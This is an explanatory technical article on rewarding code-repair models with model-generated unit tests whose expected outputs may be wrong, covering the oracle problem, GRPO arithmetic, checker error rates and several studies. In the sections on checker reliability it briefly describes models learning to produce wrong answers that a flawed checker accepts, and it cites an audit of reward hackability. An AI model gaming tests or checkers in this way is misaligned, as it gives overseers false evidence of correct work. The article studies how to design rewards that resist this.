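# Generated tests as hints, not ground truth: designing rewards when expected outputs may be wrong

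## Generated tests, wrong expected outputs and reinforcement learning

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected output, the value that a correct program should return. Programmers used to write all such tests by hand, but language models now write many of them. Almost any input will serve, but the model has to predict the expected output, and its prediction is sometimes wrong. A person who looks into a failing test can notice such a mistake. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts automatically and making the high-scoring ones more likely, without a person checking the failures. If the score depends on matching a wrong expected output, training favours programs that return that wrong output.

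### The oracle problem

Software testers named this difficulty the oracle problem long before language models. An oracle is anything that distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones, and the problem is that oracles are hard to obtain. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. It reports that nearly four decades of research had brought many advances in generating test inputs automatically, but none of them settled whether the program's output for a generated input was correct. The survey also defines a "ground truth" oracle, which always gives the right answer, and concedes that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases.

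*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses a leap-year function to show why expected outputs are harder to produce than inputs. Any year can serve as an input, but checking the function's answer for 1900 requires knowing that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

Language models have made tests easy to produce, but expected outputs are still harder to get right than inputs. *DuET* (2026) splits test generation into producing an input and predicting the output from the problem description and that input, and describes output prediction as the part that remains difficult. For *Nexus* (2025), researchers had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write unit tests from the problem descriptions in seven benchmarks, then examined the incorrect tests by hand. On six of the benchmarks, 80 to 91% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output and the rest had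 a bad input; on the seventh, TestEval, none of the errors came from the input. These percentages cover only the incorrect tests, and the share of all tests that are incorrect varies a great deal with the model and the problems. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), even the better of two small models was wrong too often for its outputs to serve as a reward.

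A wrong expected output can't be detected from the text of a test alone. Mughal and Bilal point out that two tests can look identical even though one rests on a written specification and the other only on what a model absorbed in training. Their review therefore sorts oracles by the evidence that could be cited for a verdict, such as a specification, a separately written program, the behaviour of the existing code, or only the model's own knowledge. Just over half of the studies they reviewed use no specification to reach verdicts. The ranking of these sources is conceptual, and a sloppy specification can be worse than a well-checked program, but it is still useful to ask what evidence supports the expected output of any generated test.

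### The street-lantern problem

*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small programming exercise. Lanterns stand at given positions along a street that runs from 0 to some length. All lanterns have the same light radius, and the task is to find the smallest radius that lights the whole street.

The correct answer is the largest of three values: the distance from the start of the street to the first lantern, the distance from the last lantern to the end, and half the widest gap between neighbouring lanterns. The flawed program in the example leaves out the first value. It still passes all the problem's public tests, because the missing distance doesn't determine the answer in any of them.

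On a street of length 10 with lanterns at 8 and 9, the lantern at 8 has to light everything back to 0, so the true answer is 8.0. The flawed program compares the distance to the far end (1) with half the gap between the lanterns (0.5) and returns 1.0.

Two models share the work of catching and mending such a bug. The test writer generates tests, ideally after reading the current program, so that it can aim at a weakness. The fixer receives the problem, the current program and a test, and writes a repaired program. (Tang and colleagues call the test writer the Auditor, and train a single model to play both roles.)

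Suppose the test writer picks the input above and gives 8.0 as the expected output. The program returns 1.0, so the test fails. A competent fixer finds that the code never uses the distance to the first lantern and corrects this. The repaired program gives the right answer for every street.

Suppose instead that the test writer picks the same input but makes a reasoning mistake. It treats the dark stretch from 0 to 8 as if there were a lantern at each end, halves its length, and gives 4.0 as the expected output. The flawed program still fails the test. A fixer trying to satisfy the test will correctly make the program account for the distance to the first lantern, but will use half that distance so that the program returns 4.0. With a radius of 4, the lantern at 8 reaches back only to 4, so the first four units of the street stay dark.

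A test writer that has read the flawed code may make a different mistake that is harder to notice, following the code's logic and giving 1.0 as the expected output. The flawed program then passes the test. Mughal and Bilal describe this weakness in any oracle that treats the existing code as correct. Such an oracle can catch later changes to the program's behaviour but not a bug already present.

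### Reference solutions and hidden tests

Sorting good tests from bad ones during training requires something more reliable than the test writer, such as a reference solution, which is a program that the people running the training assume to be correct. They run it on the generated input, and the test is valid if the result agrees with the expected output. A valid test is bug-revealing if the current program fails it. The lantern test is both valid and bug-revealing with an expected output of 8.0, and neither with 4.0 or 1.0. The program fails the 4.0 version even though that test is invalid, so a failure alone is not enough to establish a bug.

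Training also needs trusted tests that the fixer never sees, called hidden tests, which are used only to compute its reward. Hiding them stops the fixer from writing code that recognises a few known inputs. They also reveal regressions, which are repairs that break a test the program passed before.

Generated tests can be cleaned before use if a trusted program is available. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI did this for 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, whose official tests are not public. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate candidate tests. DeepSeek-AI then used submissions known to be correct to remove invalid tests, and selected from the rest those that caught faults in incorrect submissions. The surviving tests can be trusted because they were checked against accepted human submissions, regardless of how the inputs were generated.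 This method requires an existing correct program, which a programmer fixing a real bug usually doesn't have.

### How a score becomes training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and assigns the reward, commonly 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with an answer key; for code, it runs the submitted code against tests. DeepSeek-AI chose such rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks because, during large-scale training, it had seen models get reward from learned scoring models without doing the task properly.

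A widely used algorithm for turning these rewards into learning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For one task, the model writes a group of G answers. The checker gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm converts the reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here "mean" is the average reward in the group and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Each answer is judged only against the others in its group, and the group average replaces a separate model that would estimate how hard the task is.

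When all answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the strength of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which for k correct answers out of G equals √(k(G − k))/G. The update is therefore strongest when half the answers are correct. Groups with identical rewards are common even with a perfect checker. At the usual group size of eight, Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems.

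The lantern problem shows how a wrong expected output affects this arithmetic. Suppose the fixer writes eight repairs of the flawed program. Two are correct and return 8.0 on the test input, one adds half the missing distance and returns 4.0, and five leave the bug unfixed and return 1.0. The reward is 1 if a repair's output matches the expected output of the generated test and 0 otherwise. The advantages are then as follows.

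| Expected output in the test | Each of 2 correct repairs (return 8.0) | The 1 half-distance repair (returns 4.0) | Each of 5 unrepaired programs (return 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 (true) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 4.0 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1.0 | −1.29 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the true output, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct repair gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73. When the expected output is 4.0, the only program that matches is one that gets the geometry wrong. Because it is the only match in its group, its advantage is larger than a correct repair gets with the true output, and the correct repairs become slightly less likely. When the expected output is 1.0, training rewards leaving the bug in place. The error in the last row, where no repair produces the expected output, does the least harm. Every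 program gets zero reward, so the group provides no training signal and the two correct repairs are not reinforced.

### False positives and false negatives

Errors in a test affect training by causing errors in the reward. A false positive is a wrong program that earns the reward, and a false negative is a correct program that does not. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong programs that the checker accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct programs that it rejects. With 4.0 as the expected output, the lantern test accepts one of the six wrong programs and rejects both correct ones, so it produces both kinds of error. With 6.0, it produces only false negatives.

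Tests with correct expected outputs can still produce false positives. The public tests for the lantern problem may all be valid, but the flawed program passes them because no input places the first lantern far enough from the start of the street to expose the bug. A reward based on those tests alone would reinforce the flawed program.

Gupta and Joshi combine the two rates into a single number in their survey of unreliable checkers, *Checking the Checkers* (2026). If a checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly correct, the expected reward gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks by the factor

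J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).

A perfect checker has J = 1. One that accepts 10% of wrong programs and rejects 20% of correct ones has J = 0.7, so the reward keeps 70% of the true signal. At J = 0 correct and wrong answers receive the same reward on average, and below zero wrong answers receive more. The lantern group gives J = 1 for the expected output 8.0, J = 0 for 6.0, about −0.17 for 4.0 and about −0.83 for 1.0. In a real training run J describes the checker over many tasks, so a few tests like these weaken the signal in proportion to their number, at least as long as the errors are random. That is a strong assumption, because a model under training can learn which wrong answers a checker accepts and produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

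### Deciding the reward or informing the fixer

When some generated tests have wrong expected outputs, a designer can let the expected output decide the reward, as in the table above, or can show the test to the fixer as information and base the reward on something else. Tang and colleagues do the latter in the last stage of their fixer's training. They show it the generated test as a hint and compute the reward from hidden tests alone.

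The lantern test with the wrong output 4.0 illustrates the difference. The test is still useful as a hint, because its input puts both lanterns at the far end of the street, where the missing check matters, and the large gap between 4.0 and the program's 1.0 draws attention to it. A fixer that copies the number, adding a check that uses half the distance to the first lantern, gains nothing on the hidden tests. Half the distance is too small whenever the first distance determines the answer, and on all other streets the flawed program was already right. A fixer that takes the test as a reason to reread the problem, and uses the full distance, passes every hidden test in which the first stretch of street is the widest to light. The second repair therefore earns a higher reward, even though the first is the one that matches the generated test.

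This works only if the hidden tests include such a street, and somebody has to supply their expected outputs. Using generated tests as hints therefore reduces how much depends on the test writer's accuracy, but it still requires trusted answers. A wrong expected output can still lead the fixer to try to repair a bug that does not exist, and if all eight repairs in a group make this mistake, they all receive zero reward and the fixer learns nothing from them.

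## Measuring how often generated tests are wrong

Anyone who plans to use generated tests as hints should find out how often their expected outputs are wrong, particularly in the tests that a program fails. A fixer acts mainly on those failed tests, which are wrong much more often than generated tests in general. The share of all generated tests that are valid therefore overstates how reliable the hints are.

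### Counting valid and bug-revealing tests

For each problem with a reference solution, the fixer writes a program and the test writer writes a test for it. Each test falls into one of four groups, based on how its expected output compares with the outputs of the fixer's program and the reference solution. The examples in the table use the flawed lantern program on a street of length 10.

| | Program passes the test | Program fails the test |
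|---|---|---|
| Expected output is right | Valid, but shows no bug (lanterns at 1 and 9, expected output 4.0) | Valid and bug-revealing (lanterns at 8 and 9, expected output 8.0) |
| Expected output is wrong | Invalid, and repeats the program's mistake (lanterns at 8 and 9, expected output 1.0) | Invalid, and contradicts the program (lanterns at 8 and 9, expected output 4.0) |

Tang and colleagues ran this kind of audit on the tests that their trained test writer produced over five rounds of testing and repair. The problems came from APPS and CodeContests, two collections of programming-contest tasks. The researchers dropped the tests for problems that had no reference solution and called the remaining tests checkable. They left out their other two benchmarks because they had no Python reference solutions for those.

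| | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable tests | 1,039 | 541 |
| Valid | 785 (75.6%) | 383 (70.8%) |
| Valid and bug-revealing | 134 | 173 |
| Valid, program already correct on the input | 651 | 210 |
| Invalid | 254 (24.4%) | 158 (29.2%) |

Checking generated tests against a reference solution is convenient, but the solution can disagree with the problem description. In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) define a valid test more strictly. Its input must be legal under the description, and every correct program must return its expected output. If a problem allows several answers, comparison with a single reference solution marks a test as invalid when its expected output is acceptable but differs from the reference's. If the input breaks the problem's rules, the reference may still return an output, and a test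 that matches it counts as valid. An audit should therefore check inputs against the stated constraints and set aside problems with more than one right answer.

### When a test contradicts the program

When the fixer's program fails a generated test, either the program is wrong on that input, the expected output is wrong, or both are. An estimate of how likely the test is to be right would help the fixer.

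On APPS, 134 tests were right and contradicted the program. If all 254 invalid tests contradicted it too, the chance that a contradicting test was right is

134 / (134 + 254) ≈ 35%.

On APPS, the test writer's expected outputs were right three times in four, but they may have been wrong in nearly two out of three cases where its test contradicted the program. On CodeContests the same calculation gives 173 / (173 + 158), or about 52%.

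This happens because the program was already correct on most of the inputs. On APPS, it passed 651 of the 785 valid tests, and the fixer had nothing to repair on those. But a wrong expected output nearly always makes a test fail, whether or not the program has a bug. The failed tests therefore include most of the test writer's wrong tests but only a small share of its valid ones. Similarly, when doctors screen for a rare disease with a fairly accurate test, most positive results are false.

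Write v for the share of tests that are valid and b for the share of valid tests that reveal a bug. Then

chance that a contradicting test is right ≥ vb / (vb + 1 − v).

When v is 75%, this bound exceeds one half only if more than a third of the valid tests reveal a bug. Only 17% did on APPS, compared with 45% on CodeContests, because the CodeContests problems are harder and more bugs remained in the programs. So contradictions were more reliable on CodeContests, even though the test writer was slightly less accurate there.

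The formula gives a lower bound because some invalid tests don't contradict the program. Their expected output repeats the program's own mistake (the lower left of the first table). These tests should be excluded from the denominator, but Tang and colleagues' counts don't separate them out. The APPS figure would reach one half if 120 of the 254 invalid tests were of this kind. Such tests can occur only on inputs where the program is wrong, since a wrong expected output always contradicts a correct program. Both percentages also have a sampling error of about five points either way, and probably more, because several tests can come from the same problem.

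The result also depends on whose programs are tested. As the fixer improves, fewer valid tests find a bug, so b falls. If b fell to 5% on APPS and the test writer's accuracy stayed the same, the lower bound would drop from 35% to 13%. The test writer would then need to be right more than 95% of the time to guarantee that most contradictions were correct. An audit that uses an old collection of buggy programs can fail to detect this change. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the outputs of the model being trained, at the start and end of the run. It makes sense to do the same for hints, using the current fixer's programs as the sample.

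### Inputs that expose bugs and outputs that are hard to predict

A test writer could raise its validity rate by choosing easy inputs, but easy inputs find few bugs. Prasad and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the next palindrome after a number, and a faulty version that works only for multiples of 10. The faulty version passes a valid test on 120, with the expected output 121, but fails one on 123, with the expected output 131, so only the second test reveals the bug.

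They measure the two abilities separately and then together:

- Attack rate: how often the faulty program and the reference solution give different results on the generated input.
- Output accuracy: how often the expected output matches the reference solution's result.
- Both together: how often one test satisfies both conditions, which makes it bug-revealing.

Their hardest dataset has 170 faulty programs for short Python tasks. Each program passes between 50% and 95% of its problem's tests, so the bugs are subtle. The researchers used two prompts. One contained only the task description and asked for a valid test. The other also included the faulty program and asked for a test it would fail. The last column below is the lower bound from the previous section, calculated from their figures.

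| Model and prompt | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Both together | Contradictions that are right (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, description only | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, asked for a failing test | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, description only | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, asked for a failing test | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% | 36% |
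| GPT-4o, description only | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% | 29% |
| GPT-4o, asked for a failing test | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3, description only | 24.3% | 63.5% | 17.8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3, asked for a failing test | 54.3% | 58.0% | 33.3% | 44% |

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, asking for a failing test raised the attack rate by 13.5 points but lowered output accuracy by 16.5, so the share of bug-revealing tests barely changed. Two Llama models of similar size showed the same pattern. Prasad and colleagues' explanation is that inputs that expose bugs tend to be edge cases, and the right answer is harder to work out for those. This fits their figures for the small Qwen model, which predicted the right output for 52% of bug-exposing inputs when it saw only the description, but for only 37% when it was trying to find such inputs.

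However, the comparison is confounded because the prompt that asks for a failing test also contains the faulty program. Some of the lost accuracy may come from seeing that program rather than from harder inputs.

The trade-off is also much weaker in the larger models. Output accuracy rose slightly for Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o and fell by about five points for DeepSeek-V3, while the attack rate at least doubled for all three. The trade-off therefore looks more like a weakness of small models than a general property of tests. Training can ease it too, since Prasad and colleagues' recipe raised all three measures for every model they tried it on. But GPT-4o still produced a bug-revealing test only one time in three, on a dataset where every program had a bug. These models are from 2024 and newer ones may well do better, but the calculation in the last column is still worth repeating for them.

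### What faulty code does to the expected output

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, asked 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, to write tests for tasks from three programming benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, 72.4% of the tests were correct when the prompt contained only the task description, 73.9% when it also contained a correct program, and 47.1% when it contained the description and an incorrect program.

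The description did little to help the models write correct tests. When they were given only the incorrect program, 47.0% of their tests were right. When GPT-4 also had a description, at least 97% of its wrong tests on one benchmark had a wrong expected output rather than a bad input, much as in the *Nexus* experiments.

One result is more encouraging for systems like Tang and colleagues', in which a single model both writes and tests programs. Replacing a correct program with an incorrect one lowered accuracy by an average of 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 when the model had written it. The effect varied widely between models, though, and a few did better with the incorrect code.

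Lower accuracy doesn't show that the tests copy the bug. Huang and colleagues tried to measure copying by counting how many tests the incorrect program passed. It passed 34.8% when the models had read that program and 26.3% when they had read a correct one. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, object that a buggy program is right on most inputs, so it will pass many valid tests. In their data, about 94% of the tests that buggy code passed were valid. They count a test as misguided only if the buggy version passes it and the fixed version fails it, which is the lower-left group in the first table.

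The researchers used 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects and their fixes. They gave 11 models, mostly from 2025, either the buggy or the fixed version of each method and ran the generated tests on both versions.

| Code in the prompt | Misguided tests | Bug-revealing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy version | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed version | 0.46% | 8.51% |

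With buggy code in the prompt, the models wrote more tests that confirmed the bug than tests that revealed it. For example, one Java method should treat two pieces of text as equal if their characters match, even when they are stored as different types of object. The buggy version returns false when it compares "abc" stored as two different types, and a model that had read it wrote a test with false as the expected result.

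The researchers also checked the probability other models assigned to these tests, given each version of the code. Misguided tests were more probable given the buggy version, and bug-revealing tests were more probable given the fixed one, which supports the view that the code itself shifts the prediction.

Better models may also be misled by buggy code. In Zhao and colleagues' data, models that wrote a higher share of bug-revealing tests from fixed code also tended to write a higher share of misguided tests from buggy code (a correlation of 0.72). A model that follows code well will also follow its mistakes. Huang and colleagues, working with older models, found no clear link between a model's coding ability and how easily bad code misled it, so the question is open.

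The Java setting is harder than contest programming in one respect, because Zhao and colleagues' models had no separate problem description and had to infer a method's purpose from its name, its surroundings and the faulty code. The researchers therefore had the model first write a short specification of what the method should do, then generate tests from that specification with the code removed. Misguided tests fell to 2.69% and bug-revealing tests rose to 4.50%. Leaving the buggy code in the prompt beside the specification lost most of the benefit, with 3.80% misguided and 3.17% bug-revealing tests. Hiding the program from the test writer doesn't always help, however, since Tang and colleagues' system produced fewer correct programs when they did so.

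Misguided tests also complicate the calculation for the fixer. If a test writer starts copying the program's mistakes instead of making unrelated ones, fewer of its invalid tests contradict the program, so a larger share of the contradictions are right. The tests are no better, however, and a fixer that treats a pass as a sign of correctness will now leave bugs in place. An audit should therefore report all four groups from the first table.

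### The 61.9% figure for repair tests

Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective, a much higher error rate than Tang and colleagues report. The figure comes from Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), which uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with the fix the project adopted. Some of the benchmark's test suites accept wrong fixes. For 11 tasks selected for repair, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write additional tests to reject particular wrong fixes, and ran each new test on the project's own fix, which a sound test must accept.

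Of 111 generated tests, 40 passed on the correct fix and 65 failed. The other six produced no result because they crashed or the script skipped them. Excluding these, the defect rate is 65 out of 105, or about 62%.

The share of defective tests differs from the share of wrong expected outputs. Rajan examined six defective tests from a companion run, all of which a model judge had approved. Three of them expected behaviour that the correct code doesn't have. One, for example, asserted that a Django function for escaping text decodes HTML entities, when it should encode them. The other three broke for mechanical reasons, such as referring to a module under the wrong name or passing the same argument twice. Two of the six were also supposed to reject a "wrong" fix that was actually the correct one.

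The sample is small, with one model and tasks from only two projects. A failed test also triggered another attempt, so difficult tasks probably contributed more than their share of the 111. Gupta and Joshi cite only this study for their broader finding that tests written by models mostly err by rejecting correct programs. The audit is good evidence that tests for large codebases need to be run against a known fix before anyone relies on them, but 62% is a poor estimate of how often generated tests will be wrong elsewhere.

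*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) also found a mix of causes in a sample of 100 invalid tests from two Python benchmarks. The most common, at 28%, was requiring behaviour that was not in the specification. Another 19% used the wrong function or called it incorrectly. Two annotators agreed on the cause in 79% of cases, so the categories are approximate. Still, they suggest that some invalid tests come from gaps in the specification, which better arithmetic by the test writer would not fix.

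At the other extreme, *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) reports wrong expected outputs in 623 of 14,320 generated tests, or 4.4%. That experiment concerns regression testing, which treats the existing implementation as correct, so a test whose expected output came from a bug in that implementation would count as right.

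## What happens when generated outputs decide the reward

A fixer rewarded for passing generated tests also learns from the errors in those tests. The harm depends on the kind of error as well as how common it is. Researchers who simulated random errors found that models could tolerate many of them, while researchers who trained models on answers that were actually wrong found lasting damage. Wrong expected outputs are more like those wrong answers than like random errors, but the mathematics of random errors is still the best place to start.

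### How much signal one generated test carries

The signal factor J comes from a short calculation. Let r* be the reward that a program deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the reward it actually gets. A wrong program gets a reward of 1 with a probability equal to the false-positive rate (FP). A correct program gets it with a probability of 1 minus the false-negative rate (FN). One formula covers both cases:

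expected r = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × r* = FP + J × r*

Every program's expected reward includes the constant FP, correct or not, so FP cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Only the term J × r* separates correct programs from wrong ones.

When the reward comes from a single generated test, J depends on three probabilities:

- p is the chance that the test is valid.
- a is the chance that a wrong program passes a valid test.
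- b is the chance that a wrong program passes an invalid test.

If each input has only one right answer, a correct program passes every valid test and fails every invalid one, so FN = 1 − p. A wrong program may pass a test of either kind, so FP = pa + (1 − p)b. Putting these into the definition of J gives

J = 1 − [pa + (1 − p)b] − (1 − p) = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

For a wrong program, p(1 − a) is the chance that the test reveals its bug, and (1 − p)b is the chance that the test is invalid and repeats its mistake. J is the difference between the two. (CURE, a training method that a later section describes, rewards the test writer with the same quantity.)

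Suppose that 75% of tests are valid, about the share that Tang and colleagues found on APPS, and that wrong programs pass 60% of the valid tests and 5% of the invalid ones. Then

J = 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.2875

The false-positive rate is 46.25% and the false-negative rate is 25%, so the reward keeps about 29% of the true signal (J ≈ 0.29). Most of this loss would remain even if every expected output were correct. If every test were valid but the tests still caught only 40% of wrong programs, J would be 0.4. Trusted tests can be just as weak, which a later section covers.

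However weak the tests are, J can fall below zero only if some expected outputs are wrong. Suppose p is still 75%, but valid tests catch only one wrong program in ten (a = 0.9) and half of the wrong programs pass the invalid tests (b = 0.5) because the test writer has copied their mistakes. J is then 0.075 − 0.125 = −0.05, so wrong programs earn slightly more than correct ones even though three-quarters of the tests are right.

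Adding more tests helps only up to a point. If a program must pass n tests to earn the reward, a correct program earns it only when all n tests are valid. With the original numbers, and assuming that the tests are independent and all wrong programs are equally hard to catch, J is 0.29 for one test, 0.35 for two, 0.32 for three and 0.22 for five. Each extra test removes some false positives but also adds a chance that a wrong expected output will reject a correct program.

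### Random errors mostly slow training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J means for training with GRPO. Let w be the share of wrong programs among those the model writes for a task. The rewards of correct and wrong programs differ by J on average, and GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the advantages differ by J/σ. In a simplified model with one kind of correct program and one kind of wrong program, training changes w at the rate

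dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong programs die out. If it is zero, training drifts, and if it is below zero, wrong programs take over. A small positive J makes learning slower but leads to the same place. By Rad and colleagues' estimate, training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5, which suggests about three and a half times as many at 0.2875.

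The experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,239 Python problems and used another 594 for validation. The model wrote eight programs per problem. Real tests scored each program, and a random draw then changed some of the results. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
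|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results clearly change direction at J = 0. The two rows with J = 0.3, close to the worked example, show gains of 1.8 and 3.2 points, compared with 8.0 points under a perfect checker. They also suggest that, at the same J, false positives reduce the gain more than false negatives do, which matters for generated tests because so many wrong programs pass them.

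The claim that noise changes only the speed is less secure. The runs stopped after two passes through the data, too early to see whether the noisy ones would catch up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) reports experiments that trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with controlled false positives and false negatives. Using more compute to generate more answers per problem did not close the accuracy gap. Many training setups also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty the share of wrong programs settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training would not remove the gap.

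Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, got a more encouraging result with errors that affected a whole group at once. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection, each with three tests. With a set probability, the noise rate, they turned every pass in a group into a failure and every failure into a pass. With clean rewards, the trained model passed 89.0% of the tests for 90 validation problems. The score stayed within one point of that at noise rates up to 20%, was about two points lower at 30%, and fell substantially from 40%. These estimates are rough. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

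Whole-group inversion is easy to analyse. It turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage A and leaves its size unchanged. The average advantage is therefore

(1 − f) × A + f × (−A) = (1 − 2f) × A

At f = 0.3, the average push in the right direction is 40% of what it would be without errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time training returned to a problem, so a group with inverted rewards on one visit would usually get correct ones on the next. They say their experiments do not cover a checker that keeps making the same mistakes.

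### A wrong expected output stays wrong

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on what the answer contains. Wrong expected outputs cause systematic errors. When the lantern test expects 4.0, it rejects every correct program and accepts every program that uses half the first distance, no matter how many times training repeats the test.

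The average J doesn't show this. In the worked example, J is 0.4 on the tasks with valid tests and −0.05 on the others, which averages to 0.2875 when weighted by the share of tasks in each group. By Rad and colleagues' rule, training pushes the wrong way on a quarter of the tasks. The fixer can still improve on those tasks, but only through what it learns from the rest.

Writing a new test at each visit to a problem would make the errors less persistent, but a test writer that has misread the problem once may well misread it again.

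In a group of eight programs scored against a wrong expected output, three might be correct, one might return exactly that wrong output, and four might have other mistakes. As in the lantern example with 4.0, GRPO gives the program that returns the wrong output an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38, whether or not it is correct. The advantages would be the same if all seven were correct.

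With Plesner and colleagues' inversion, each of the five wrong programs in the same group would get an advantage of +0.77 and each correct one −1.29. That is harsher on the correct programs, but it spreads the gains over several unrelated mistakes, and the next visit to the problem would probably undo the damage. A wrong expected output favours the same mistake on every visit, and the effect grows as that mistake becomes more common. When k of the eight programs match the wrong output, their advantages add up to √(k(8 − k)), which rises from 2.65 for one program to 4 for four.

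The fixer learns nothing from a wrong output that no program returns, like 6.0 in the lantern example. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for mathematics, where the "label" is the stored answer to a problem. They call a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. For a fixer, how active a wrong output is depends on how often its programs return it. If 1% of them do, a group of eight contains at least one such program about 8% of the time. That rises to 34% of the time if 5% do, and 94% if 30% do.

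Inactive labels also weaken training when the dataset is small, because they leave the model fewer problems to learn from. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some of the answers with text that the model was unlikely to write. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 24.8% before training to 44.5% when a tenth of the labels were wrong, but only to 36.1% when half were.

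They also observed some of the carry-over that a fixer would depend on. When half the labels were wrong, the model's true accuracy on the mislabelled problems at first rose about as fast as on the others, then fell behind. They used this pattern to replace suspect labels during training. That method belongs with the later discussion of generated labels.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

Wrong expected outputs are probably most harmful when they match what the fixer's own faulty programs tend to return. A test writer can easily produce such outputs if it is the same model as the fixer, or if it has read the faulty code and followed its logic.

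Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran the closest equivalent experiment in mathematics. Earlier researchers had collected wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained the same model on them as if they were correct, and reported surprisingly small losses in performance. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognise an equivalent form. They used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a model judge and manual inspection to remove such cases, which cut 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

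They then trained the model using GRPO with a group size of 16. Compared with training on correct answers, training only on wrong ones lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on AMC problems. The model trained only on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, with no sign of a safe threshold.

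The training curves match the calculation for the group of eight. The average reward was 149% higher when wrong answers were rewarded than when correct ones were, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. Its answers also became less varied. When Zhu and Kang gave it several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. A rising reward curve is therefore poor evidence of progress if a generated test supplies the reward.

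An expected output that is far from anything the fixer normally produces may still do harm. Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as answers, which the model should rarely match, and it ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. They do not explain the collapse in detail. Rare lucky matches may have caused it, since a single match in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87 and rewards reasoning that has nothing to do with the problem.

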